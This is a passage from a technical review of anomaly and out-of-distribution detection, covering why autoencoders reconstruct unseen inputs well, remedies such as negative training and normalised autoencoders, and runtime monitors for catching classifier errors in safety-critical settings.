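| Deep SVDD, latent distance | 0.980 | 0.885 |

Kernel density estimation gives an image a high score if few training images are close to it. Neither it nor isolation forest uses a neural network, yet both did much worse on fives than on zeros, so the autoencoder is not the main cause of the gap. Deep SVDD trains an encoder to place normal images close to a fixed centre and uses the distance from that centre as the score. It improved on the autoencoder by 0.10 for fives but by almost nothing for zeros, where there was little room for improvement.

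One cause is that fives vary more than zeros. Most zeros are single closed loops that differ mainly in width, slant and thickness. The top bar of a five can be long, short or detached, and the lower curve can end early or curl back towards the stem.

The display shows that if all fives have the same shape and differ only in brightness, one bottleneck unit is enough to copy them. A zero at full brightness then has an error of 2.8, compared with 2.33 for a five in the original test, so the reverse test is no harder when the fives don't vary in shape.

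Suppose that some fives curl at the bottom and partly light the lower left segment, up to a brightness of 0.5, independently of the other segments. To copy these fives, the autoencoder needs a second unit for the lower left. But a six is a five with the lower left fully lit, so the network now copies sixes with an error of 0. The error of a zero falls from 2.8 to 1.8. Latent distance can still detect the six, because the second unit's value is 1 for a six and at most 0.5 for any five. Something similar may explain why latent distance helped more with real fives than with zeros.

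Fives also share strokes with other digits. On a seven-segment display, a six and a nine each differ from a five by one segment, while only an eight is that close to a zero. *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning* (2017) describes a handwritten five as part of a six and a three as part of an eight. When Lin and colleagues treated fives as normal, a three that looked like a five got a low anomaly score. An oddly written five had a lower latent score than an eight and a nine, but a higher image score.

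Other digits with complex shapes cause the same difficulty. In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) trained an autoencoder only on eights, and it also made good copies of ones, fives, sixes and nines. They argue that a latent space able to represent a complex shape can also represent some simpler ones, which would explain why zeros and ones work better than eights as the normal digit. In the results of Denouden and colleagues, reconstruction error performed worst when eights were the normal digit, with an AUROC of 0.778 at the best width.

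### One digit as the anomaly

The test can also be reversed, with one digit as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. The network then has to copy nine digits, which together contain nearly every stroke of the tenth. In An and Cho's version, their ordinary autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.825 with zeros as the anomaly and 0.792 with fives.

In a book chapter on anomaly detection with variational autoencoders, Tonnaer compared networks with 2 and 32 latent units in this setting. The score came from the quantity the networks maximise in training, including the penalty on the latent distributions. The table gives the AUROC for each anomalous digit.

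| Anomalous digit | 2 latent units | 32 latent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The narrower network did better for every digit except 4. With 32 units, the AUROC for 1s was 0.09, so in about nine out of ten pairs the unfamiliar 1 looked more normal than a digit from the training classes. Tonnaer suspects that the wider network has too much capacity and implicitly learns to copy the missing digit. The narrower network's copies support this, because Tonnaer found that it turned anomalous digits into images of normal digits, which produces a large error.

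Capacity may not fully explain the result for ones. Even PCA, which can only make linear copies, had an AUROC of just 0.205 for them in An and Cho's test. Li, Kiringa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring Deep Anomaly Detection Methods Based on Capsule Net* that a one covers far fewer pixels than an eight, so its squared error can be smaller even if its copy is worse.

In the extreme case, a network could return a blank image for every input. Its error would then be the sum of the squared pixel values, so thin digits would get the lowest scores. Ones would look easy to distinguish from other digits when they were the normal class, but would be nearly impossible to detect as anomalies. Real autoencoders show the same pattern. With ones as the normal digit, Denouden and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.998 or 0.999 at every width. Zeros are a better test of whether a network has learned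 a shape, because they usually contain a lot of ink and the blank network would give them high errors.

To correct for the amount of ink in an image, Li and colleagues divide the squared error by the length of the image vector, ‖*x*‖. In the displayed example, this gives the dim five a score of 0.21 and the noisy zero 0.07, which correctly ranks the five as more anomalous.

The correction does not help when an anomaly closely resembles a normal digit. Li and colleagues used a capsule network, a classifier in which each digit has its own group of units, and the length of the group's activation vector indicates how likely that digit is. A decoder reconstructs the image from these activations. When nines were the anomaly, the network reconstructed most of them as fours. The two shapes are so similar that the reconstruction error stayed small, and its AUROC was 0.12 lower than that of a score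 based on the classifier's top probability. When twos were the anomaly, the network reconstructed them as several different digits, including ones, threes, sixes and sevens. Both scores detected the twos well, with AUROCs of 0.970 for the error and 0.984 for the probability.

A wider bottleneck can work better when the normal data contain several digits. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an autoencoder that Bouman and Heskes had trained on fours, fives and sevens, with the other seven digits as anomalies. Widening its bottleneck from 2 to 9 units raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, probably because two units were too few to separate the three digits.

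The wider network still copied ones with a small error. Yamaç and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on the latent vectors of the first. They slightly altered the vectors of normal digits and trained the second network to restore the originals and keep its output away from the altered versions. The second network turned most ones into something like a seven, which produced a large error in latent space. Eights had a large error in the image but a small one in latent space, because the first network had already made them resemble fives. The second autoencoder raised the AUROC to 0.909, and further changes to the training raised it to 0.929.

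## Why autoencoders copy inputs they never saw

Reconstruction error works as an anomaly score only if the autoencoder copies anomalies badly. Bouman and Heskes argue that nobody can rely on this, even when the training data contain no anomalies. They prove that some autoencoders perfectly copy inputs that are very far from the training data.

### Perfect copies far from the data

The proof starts with PCA. After subtracting the mean, PCA copies *x* as *xVV*ᵀ, where the *d* columns of *V* are the directions it keeps. Any point in the kept subspace has the form *a* = *cV*ᵀ, where *c* is a row of *d* numbers. The columns of *V* are perpendicular and have length 1, so *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix, and

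*aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a*.

The copy equals the input, so the error is 0, however large the numbers in *c* are. If every training point is within a distance *R* of the mean, a point in the subspace at distance *R* + *δ* from the mean is at least *δ* from all of them. Its error is still 0, and no normal point can have a lower error.

A linear autoencoder has the same problem, because when its training error is as low as possible, it reconstructs inputs exactly as PCA does. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because the product of several matrices is another matrix. Adding biases doesn't help either, because the best ones only subtract the mean before encoding and add it back after decoding.

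ReLUs can prevent this copying in one direction but not in another. Suppose the normal points lie on the line *x*₂ = *x*₁ between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). An encoder with a single ReLU unit computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2), and the decoder halves the result and subtracts 1 to get both coordinates. The network copies every normal point perfectly. For (100, 100), the unit's activation is 202 and the copy is (100, 100), so the error is 0. For (−100, −100), the activation is 0 and the copy is (−1, −1), so the summed squared error is 19,602.

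In larger ReLU networks, if an input keeps moving away from the data in a straight line, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and the network is linear along the rest of that line. The decoder may not reverse the encoder there, so the copy can still be poor. Bouman and Heskes prove perfect copying by a ReLU network only for the case where the normal data lie on a diagonal line, and they rely on experiments for other data.

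In one study, small autoencoders with one bottleneck unit were trained on points in the plane. After training on a single cloud of 100 points, a ReLU network copied points almost perfectly in an area well outside the cloud. Its error there was lower than in much of the cloud itself. With noisy training points along a parabola, such areas were even larger.

These proofs matter more for sensor readings than for images. Two 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so an anomaly can't be arbitrarily far from the data.

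One remedy is to use units whose activations level off. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), stays between 0 and 1, so a copy cannot keep matching inputs that lie farther and farther out. In the test with a single cloud, the sigmoid network copied points well only out to about the outermost normal points. The box-shaped units of Diop and Plantevit also approach fixed values far from the data. Deep sigmoid networks are hard to train, however, because the flat parts of the sigmoid give the training procedure almost no slope to follow.

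### A search for images with a small error

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same failure in handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on fours, fives and sevens. Its bottleneck had only two units, so they could search the latent space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

One image from outside the region of the training digits had some of their features but did not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on zeros and ones, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

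The gap is large partly because the decoder made the constructed images from just two numbers, which cannot describe the small irregularities in a real digit. Even an ordinary-looking four from the decoder might therefore have a lower error than any real four. More importantly, some of these easily copied images are not digits.

The search also doesn't measure how often real anomalies go undetected. When Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for fours, fives and sevens, its AUROC on the other seven digits was still 0.866. Some areas of low error also aren't faults. At the edge of the ones, Bouman and Heskes found images of ones with an unusual slant, which a user would probably want the detector to accept.

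The failures appeared or disappeared depending on the random seed, the choice of digits and the training epoch (one pass through the training data). In some runs, an area of low error disappeared after one epoch and returned after the next. Without anomalies to test on, a user can't tell from the training error whether a particular network has this problem.

In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) found similar instability. They trained autoencoders with 19 bottleneck widths on MNIST and gave them images of random pixels. Networks with narrow bottlenecks often turned these images into digits, but which digits depended on the seed. Those with wider bottlenecks produced shapes resembling written characters, which also changed with the seed and the width. Training on digits evidently does little to determine what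 a network outputs for images very unlike digits.

Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before using an autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck. With more latent values, a grid becomes too large to search, so they suggest starting from a latent vector and repeatedly adjusting it to lower the reconstruction error.

### The identity shortcut

A simpler explanation is that the network learns to copy whatever it receives. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". The paper uses a single network to check 15 categories of objects in MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial photographs, instead of training one network per category. To prevent the shortcut, it changes the decoder and adds noise to the features, so that the network has to restore the original features instead of copying its input. Its method had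 a detection score of 96.5%, compared with 88.1% for the next best method.

*Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that a simple autoencoder learns the copying shortcut even when it trains on a single class, so mixing classes is not the only cause. Mixing classes creates a separate problem, interference between them, which adding noise does not fix.

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a narrow enough bottleneck rules out the shortcut. Suppose a linear bottleneck with *d* units takes in *D* activations and outputs *D* activations. To pass every input through unchanged, its two weight matrices would have to multiply to the *D* by *D* identity matrix. This gives *D*² equations for 2*Dd* weights, so Cai and colleagues conclude that copying every input is impossible if *d* is less than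 *D*/2. It is actually impossible whenever *d* is less than *D*, because the product of the two matrices has rank at most *d*, while the identity matrix has rank *D*.

A network that cannot copy every input may still copy some anomalies, as the single unit in the earlier example copies (100, 100). Bouman and Heskes chose a bottleneck of two units to rule out the shortcut but still found non-digits with tiny reconstruction errors. Cai and colleagues agree that narrow networks can reproduce parts of anomalies.

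Their explanation uses information theory. The latent vector should hold only enough information to describe normal images, with no spare capacity to describe a tumour. The simplest way to limit the information is to narrow the bottleneck. They tested this on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans, and the table gives the AUROC.

| Bottleneck units | RSNA (chest) | VinDr-CXR (chest) | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 (brain) |
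|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Narrowing the bottleneck from 128 units to 4 raised the AUROC by more than 0.12 for both sets of X-rays but lowered it for both sets of brain scans. The best width therefore depends on the data, and Cai and colleagues found it by testing on anomalies. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, describes choosing the width as an unsolved problem. It suggests measuring the information in the normal images and setting the bottleneck to match, but nobody had yet developed a way to do this.

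*What do we learn?* (2022) reports that some leading autoencoders for medical images failed by reproducing abnormal patterns, and others by producing blurred or misaligned copies.

### Blending between clusters

An autoencoder can also copy inputs that lie between groups of normal data. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder with a single latent value on two separate clusters of points. Some points in the gap between the clusters had smaller reconstruction errors than some normal points.

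An autoencoder can copy inputs it never saw because its decoder is continuous. As the latent value moves from one cluster of training points to the other, the decoder's output must cross the gap between them without jumping. If the encoder maps a point on this path to the matching latent value, the reconstruction error is 0. Training doesn't penalise this because there are no training points in the gap.

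Autoencoders with sigmoid activations can still reconstruct blends of their training data well. Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid network on two clusters and found a strip between them where the error was lower than for many normal points. Their image mixing a zero and a one probably shows the same effect.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, tried to prevent unwanted copying with a memory module. The decoder no longer receives the input's latent vector. Instead, it receives a mixture of stored vectors that represent typical normal data:

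1. The encoder turns the input into a latent vector.
2. The module measures the angle between this vector and each stored vector, and gives a larger weight to stored vectors that point in a similar direction. The weights add up to 1.
3. It sets small weights to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1 again.
4. The decoder makes the copy from the weighted sum of the stored vectors.

Suppose there are 100 stored vectors and the module discards every weight of 0.02 or less. If only three weights are larger, at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, the module rescales them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1. If it kept the small weights, a mixture of many stored vectors could still reproduce an anomaly. Training adjusts the stored vectors together with the rest of the network, and they stay fixed afterwards.

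Even a mixture of a few normal vectors can blend different clusters. The module also makes unusual normal inputs harder to copy, because they may not resemble any mixture of a few stored vectors. Bouman and Heskes call the loss in copying ability severe.

Cai and colleagues compared autoencoders with and without a memory module, both with 16 bottleneck units. The memory module raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.696 on the RSNA X-rays, but lowered it from 0.859 to 0.826 on Brain Tumor and from 0.826 to 0.639 on BraTS2021. A plain autoencoder with the best width did better than the one with the memory module on all four datasets. This second comparison somewhat favours the plain autoencoder, because Cai and colleagues used the test results to choose its width but did not do the same for the memory module.

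### Shared parts

An anomaly can be easy to copy because it lies between clusters or because it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement. Yoon and colleagues tested the second case with an autoencoder trained on all ten digits. They made one set of anomalies by blanking the upper or lower half of a digit, and another by joining the top of one digit to the bottom of a different one. The AUROC was 0.523 for the half digits, barely better than guessing, and 0.761 for the joined ones. They conclude that the network copies each part separately, regardless of whether the parts belong together.

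*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) compares two variational autoencoders, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothes. Despite the different training images, the features in their early layers were strongly correlated, and the correlation fell in later layers. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which digits and clothes share. If a network can build its copy from these features, it can copy unfamiliar images almost as easily as familiar ones.

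One remedy is to train the network to copy some abnormal images badly. In *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning*, Munawar and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder with 500 hidden units on all digits except threes and fives. It still copied threes and fives fairly accurately. They then alternated between training to lower the error on the eight normal digits and training to raise it on threes and fives. The new network turned threes and fives into images closer to the normal digits, while still copying sixes and eights well.

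With five rounds of negative training for each normal round, the network improved greatly even with only 1,000 threes and fives against about 50,000 normal digits. It also stopped copying random shapes, which it had never trained on. This suggests that negative training can help with unfamiliar anomalies, but the only evidence given is example images.

In a test on pictures of road surfaces, with 500 everyday photographs as anomalies, negative training raised the AUROC from about 0.875 to 0.96. The test anomalies came from the same collection as the negative examples, so the test does not measure how well the method detects other kinds of obstacle. Munawar and colleagues warn that the normal data must be less varied than the anomalies, so they do not expect the method to work with everyday photographs as normal and roads as anomalies.

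Raising the reconstruction error on negative examples without limit can ruin the rest of the network. Battikh and Lenskiy (2021), in *Latent-Insensitive Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, therefore train the autoencoder in the usual way first, then freeze everything except the bottleneck layer. They adjust this layer to raise the error on negative examples to a chosen level while keeping it low on normal data.

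In a version of their example with three coordinates, suppose the normal data have mean 0 and variances of 1, 0.2 and 0.01. A linear autoencoder with one latent value keeps *x*₁ and outputs (*x*₁, 0, 0), so the error is *x*₂² + *x*₃². If the negative examples vary only in *x*₃, the second stage of training might change the encoder's output to *x*₁ + 10*x*₃. The error is then *x*₂² + 101*x*₃².

| Input | Error before | Error after |
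|---|---|---|
| Normal data, on average | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 25.25 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The point (0, 0, 0.5) is five standard deviations from the mean, but its error was originally close to that of the average normal input. After the change, its error is clearly above that average. But the network also copies normal data less accurately, and (100, 0, 0) still has an error of 0 because the negative examples do not vary in that direction.

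The negative examples should therefore resemble the anomalies a user expects. For handwritten zeros, Battikh and Lenskiy suggest random strokes or characters from other alphabets. They warn that the network may have to reconstruct some extreme normal examples poorly to keep the error low on other normal examples and high on negative ones.

Some methods create their own negative examples. Yamaç and colleagues did this in 2026 by slightly altering the latent vectors of normal digits. This avoids the need to collect anomalies, but the altered examples may not resemble real anomalies. Bouman and Heskes point out that earlier studies that trained on noisy versions of normal data did not measure how much of their improvement came from reducing unwanted copying.

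### Small activations

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) offers an explanation for autoencoders that copy a classifier's features instead of pixels. Classifiers tend to produce smaller activations on unfamiliar images, and smaller vectors tend to have smaller reconstruction errors.

Wherever a ReLU autoencoder is linear, its copy of *x* is *Γx* + *B*, for some matrix *Γ* and vector *B*. The length of the difference between input and copy is therefore at most

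‖*I* − *Γ*‖ ‖*x*‖ + ‖*B*‖,

where *I* is the identity matrix. This limit is lower for shorter vectors. But it is only an upper limit, so a long vector can still have a small error, as (100, 100) does.

The experiments support the explanation more strongly. With CIFAR-100 photographs as normal data, Zhou switched an autoencoder from copying images to copying a classifier's features. The AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.367 for one set of anomalies and from 0.700 to 0.075 for another, so anomalies now usually had smaller errors than normal photographs.

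To correct this, Zhou divides the length of the difference by the length of the input vector. Suppose the network copies (3, 4) as (2.7, 3.6) and (0.3, 0.4) as (0, 0). In both cases the difference has length 0.5, although the second copy is much worse. Dividing by the input's length gives 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. In the experiments, this division raised the two AUROCs to 0.986 and 0.981.

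This correction takes little computation, but it needs a trained classifier and therefore labelled data. Zhou's full method also works best if the classifier is trained without the usual penalty on large weights. Removing the penalty lowered one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%, and another's from 78% to 77%.

### Normal data that form a loop

The shape of the normal data can cause the opposite error, in which normal inputs look anomalous. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) uses points on a circle as its simplest example. The angle describes each point with one number, but a continuous encoder cannot output it as a single latent value, because 0 and 360 degrees are the same point and the output would have to jump there.

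No matter how much the autoencoder is trained, its squared error will be at least 1 somewhere on a circle of radius 1. If two opposite points move half a turn around the circle, they swap places, so the difference between their latent values changes sign. Somewhere along the way, that difference must be 0. The two points at that position have the same latent value and therefore the same copy. Since they are 2 apart, at least one of them must be 1 or more from that copy.

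Batson and colleagues studied particle collisions, where conservation of energy and momentum restricts the data to a curved surface. With three outgoing particles, 12 numbers describe each collision, but the data lie on a surface equivalent to a five-dimensional sphere, so an autoencoder with five latent values must copy some ordinary collisions badly.

An autoencoder may also miss a new particle. Collisions that produce one can lie on the same surface as ordinary collisions and differ only in having a particular total mass. Even if the training data contain no collisions with this mass, the network can interpolate from those with lower and higher masses and copy the new collisions just as well. In one public challenge with simulated data, no autoencoder found the hidden particle, and several flagged anomalies in data that had none.

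The remedy is to give the latent space the same shape as the data. For the circle, the encoder could output *x*/‖*x*‖, which always has length 1, and the decoder could leave it unchanged. Every point on the circle then has a squared error of 0, and any other point has a squared error of (‖*x*‖ − 1)². The point (3, 0), for example, has a squared error of 4. But an anomaly that lies on the circle, in a gap between normal points, still has a squared error of 0.

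*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on simulated decays of top quarks. It compared an ordinary latent space with ones shaped like spheres, pairs of spheres and a related closed surface, and reports that suitable shapes separated anomalies better. Physicists can derive the right shape from conservation laws, but usually no one knows the right shape for photographs or sensor data.

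### Raising the error wherever it is low

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues does not depend on knowing why an anomaly is easy to copy. It looks for inputs with a small error and raises their error unless they resemble the normal data. To do this, it turns the reconstruction error *s*(*x*) into a probability density,

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*s*(*x*)/*T*)/*Ω*,

where *T* is a positive constant and *Ω* makes the total probability equal to 1. Training makes the normal data as probable as possible. Because the total is fixed, giving some inputs a small error uses up probability that the normal data could have had.

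This rules out the failure in Bouman and Heskes's proof. If the error is 0 along an infinitely long line, exp(−*s*/*T*) is 1 everywhere on it, and no finite *Ω* can make the total equal to 1. For a linear autoencoder with at least as many latent values as inputs, the best solution is a Gaussian distribution fitted to the data. The reconstruction error is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole input, so this one score also covers the directions that PCA ignores.

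Nobody can calculate *Ω* directly for images, so training uses samples:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder.
2. Take a latent vector and move it in small, partly random steps towards vectors whose decoded images have a smaller error.
3. Decode the result and change the image itself in the same way.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the error on the images found in this way and lower it on normal images.
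5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Once the images found in step 3 look like normal data, the two adjustments in step 4 cancel out. Unlike Munawar's method, this one generates its own negative examples, and it finds them where the network is currently most likely to miss an anomaly.

Yoon and colleagues tested it with nine digits as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. The table gives the AUROC for some digits and the average over all ten.

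| Anomalous digit | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.860 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.939 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| Average of all ten | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.955 |

The new method improved detection most for ones, which the ordinary autoencoder usually copied better than the digits it had trained on. An autoencoder trained to remove noise averaged an AUROC of only 0.731. The new method also detected the half digits and the joined digits almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992.

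With CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data, the ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting plain grey images, so it almost always copied them better than real photographs. The normalised autoencoder's AUROC was 0.963.

Part of the advantage over the ordinary autoencoder comes from the choice of bottleneck. Yoon and colleagues chose each method's width by how well it detected plain grey images, which do not require a narrow bottleneck. In a separate test with nines as the anomaly, they compared several widths:

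| Bottleneck units | Autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.550 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.723 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.926 |
| 64 | 0.506 | 0.884 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.830 |
| 256 | 0.556 | 0.732 |

With 8 units, the ordinary autoencoder reached 0.825 instead of the 0.537 in the first table. With 2 to 8 units, the normalised autoencoder did worse than the ordinary one, but its best result was 0.10 higher. It also worked well over a wider range of widths, which matters to a user who has no anomalies to help choose a width.

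The method is sensitive to how it searches for images. When Yoon and colleagues started the search from training images, as an older method does, the average AUROC was 0.679, about the same as for the ordinary autoencoder. This search stays close to the normal data, so it misses images that are far from that data but have a small reconstruction error. In shorter tests with the digit 9 as the anomaly, skipping the first step, ordinary training, gave an AUROC of 0.552, compared with 0.945 after 50 epochs of it.

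The search also makes training slow. One epoch on MNIST took 10 minutes on one graphics processor, so the 50 epochs took more than eight hours, in addition to the ordinary training. Scoring a new input takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder.

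## What a high score says about an input

An input can come from another source without the network answering it wrongly, and the network can answer wrongly without the input being dangerous. People often take a high anomaly score as a sign of any of these three things. The table shows six inputs that a bank's digit reader might receive.

| Input | High score | Other source | Wrong answer | Dangerous |
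|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seven with a bar through its stem, which the network reads correctly | yes | no | no | no |
| A digit from a new, darker scanner, which the network reads correctly | yes | yes | no | no |
| A letter in a field that a clerk retypes anyway | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A letter in the amount of a cheque that the bank pays automatically | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An ordinary-looking four in such an amount, which the network reads as a nine | no | no | yes | yes |
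| Neat digits on a forged cheque | no | no | no | yes |

A low score does not prove that an input is safe, as the misread four and the forged cheque show. It also does not prove that the input resembles the normal data, since Bouman and Heskes constructed non-digits with tiny reconstruction errors. Whether a wrong answer does harm depends on how the answer is used, which cannot be determined from the image.

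### Where someone draws the line

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on which data someone chose to train the network on. An image of the digit five is OOD for an autoencoder trained only on zeros, but not for a network trained on all ten digits.

The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is harder to draw when inputs change gradually. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the photographs in CIFAR-10 step by step. A classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures don't show where the photographs become OOD. One could call a set of images OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen level, but that definition depends on the classifier and does not apply to single images.

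Engineers may also specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The intended conditions included limits on the aircraft's position and angle. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set met these limits, so an input could closely resemble that training set and still lie outside the intended use.

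A classifier can still be right when an image's style or quality changes, but not when the image belongs to a new class. One that has only cat and dog classes will mislabel any aeroplane, though it may correctly label a cartoon or a noisy photograph of a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that users often want a network to cope with a new style, not to flag it. Coping with new styles can conflict with detecting new classes. When they trained a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outside images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on images with a changed style or quality fell by more than 10%.

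Tests of detectors often mix these changes with others. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) uses five kinds: new classes, corrupted images, synthetic images, images that show several classes, and adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to cause a wrong answer.

Even an input from a class that was absent from training may barely change a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in its features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Many dogs therefore had low scores, even though the classifier mislabelled all of them.

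A better distance measure can't fully solve this. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies, which a real detector couldn't do because it wouldn't have the anomalies in advance. With the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was still more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1.

### Looking for errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

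A detector meant to stop wrong answers can be judged by how many it stops. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can catch a network's errors by simulating a perfect detector, which flags every OOD image and no others. They used 27 pairs of normal and OOD data, with two networks each. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also misclassified some normal images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were corrupted or adversarial, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

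The share of a classifier's errors that an OOD detector can catch depends on how common OOD images are. The classifier in the brightness example misclassifies about 630 of 10,000 normal images. If it also receives 10,000 images from new classes, it misclassifies all of them, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it receives only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

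Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, built a monitor that uses the network's own mistakes. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Record the activations for the training images of that class, keeping correctly and wrongly classified images apart.
2. Of the correctly classified images, keep about a tenth, chosen from the regions where their activations are densest.
3. Measure the distances among the kept images, and from them to the wrongly classified ones. The two sets of distances usually overlap. Set the threshold to the mean of the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation.
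4. When the network assigns a new input to this class, reject the answer if the input's average distance to the kept images is above the threshold.

If the distances in the overlap were 4, 5 and 6, for example, the threshold would be 5 + 0.8 = 5.8.

Ferreira and colleagues compared SENA with Henzinger and colleagues' boxes and with three scores based on the classifier's output. They counted a rejection as correct only if the classifier's answer was wrong. The table gives each method's average rank among the five, where lower is better.

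| Change in the images | Tests | SENA | Boxes | Best output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Style or quality | 16 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Both activation-based methods did well on new classes. When style or quality changed, they rejected many correct answers, and SENA was hardly better than the output scores. Using known mistakes therefore gave no general advantage over boxes. Ferreira and colleagues also found that the activations for a wrong answer can be closer to those for a correct answer than the activations for two correct answers are to each other, which limits any monitor of this kind.

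Misclassified training images can also make a monitor accept too many inputs. When Guérin and colleagues left them out while building the boxes, the monitor caught 77% of errors, up from 75%. About 68% of rejections were justified in both cases.

A more direct approach is to train a second network to predict the first one's errors, as in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024).

In the runway study, Dario and colleagues compared three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle, the second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images, and the third used boxes around the network's activations. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The table gives percentages of all images.

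| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Boxes around activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitor of image properties flagged 19.1% of the images. The network was wrong on about 21% of those, nearly the same as its error rate on all images, so the flags were almost no help in identifying wrong answers. Of the images flagged by the boxes, the network was wrong on 38%.

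The result was different when Dario and colleagues added noise to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor of image properties caught all of these errors, while the boxes caught about one in 17. The network therefore got most of these images wrong while its activations looked ordinary.

With the weakest noise, the monitor of image properties again caught every error but also rejected nearly all the correct answers. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice, but they conclude that overall the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

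### Leaving out one class at a time

A different problem with class-split tests is that the held-out class may not be unusual. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) examines the version that treats each class in turn as the anomaly and trains the detector on the other classes without their labels.

They propose measuring beforehand how much the classes overlap. For each example, they find its *k* nearest neighbours and calculate the share that belong to a different class. The average of these shares over all *m* examples is the neighbour leakage:

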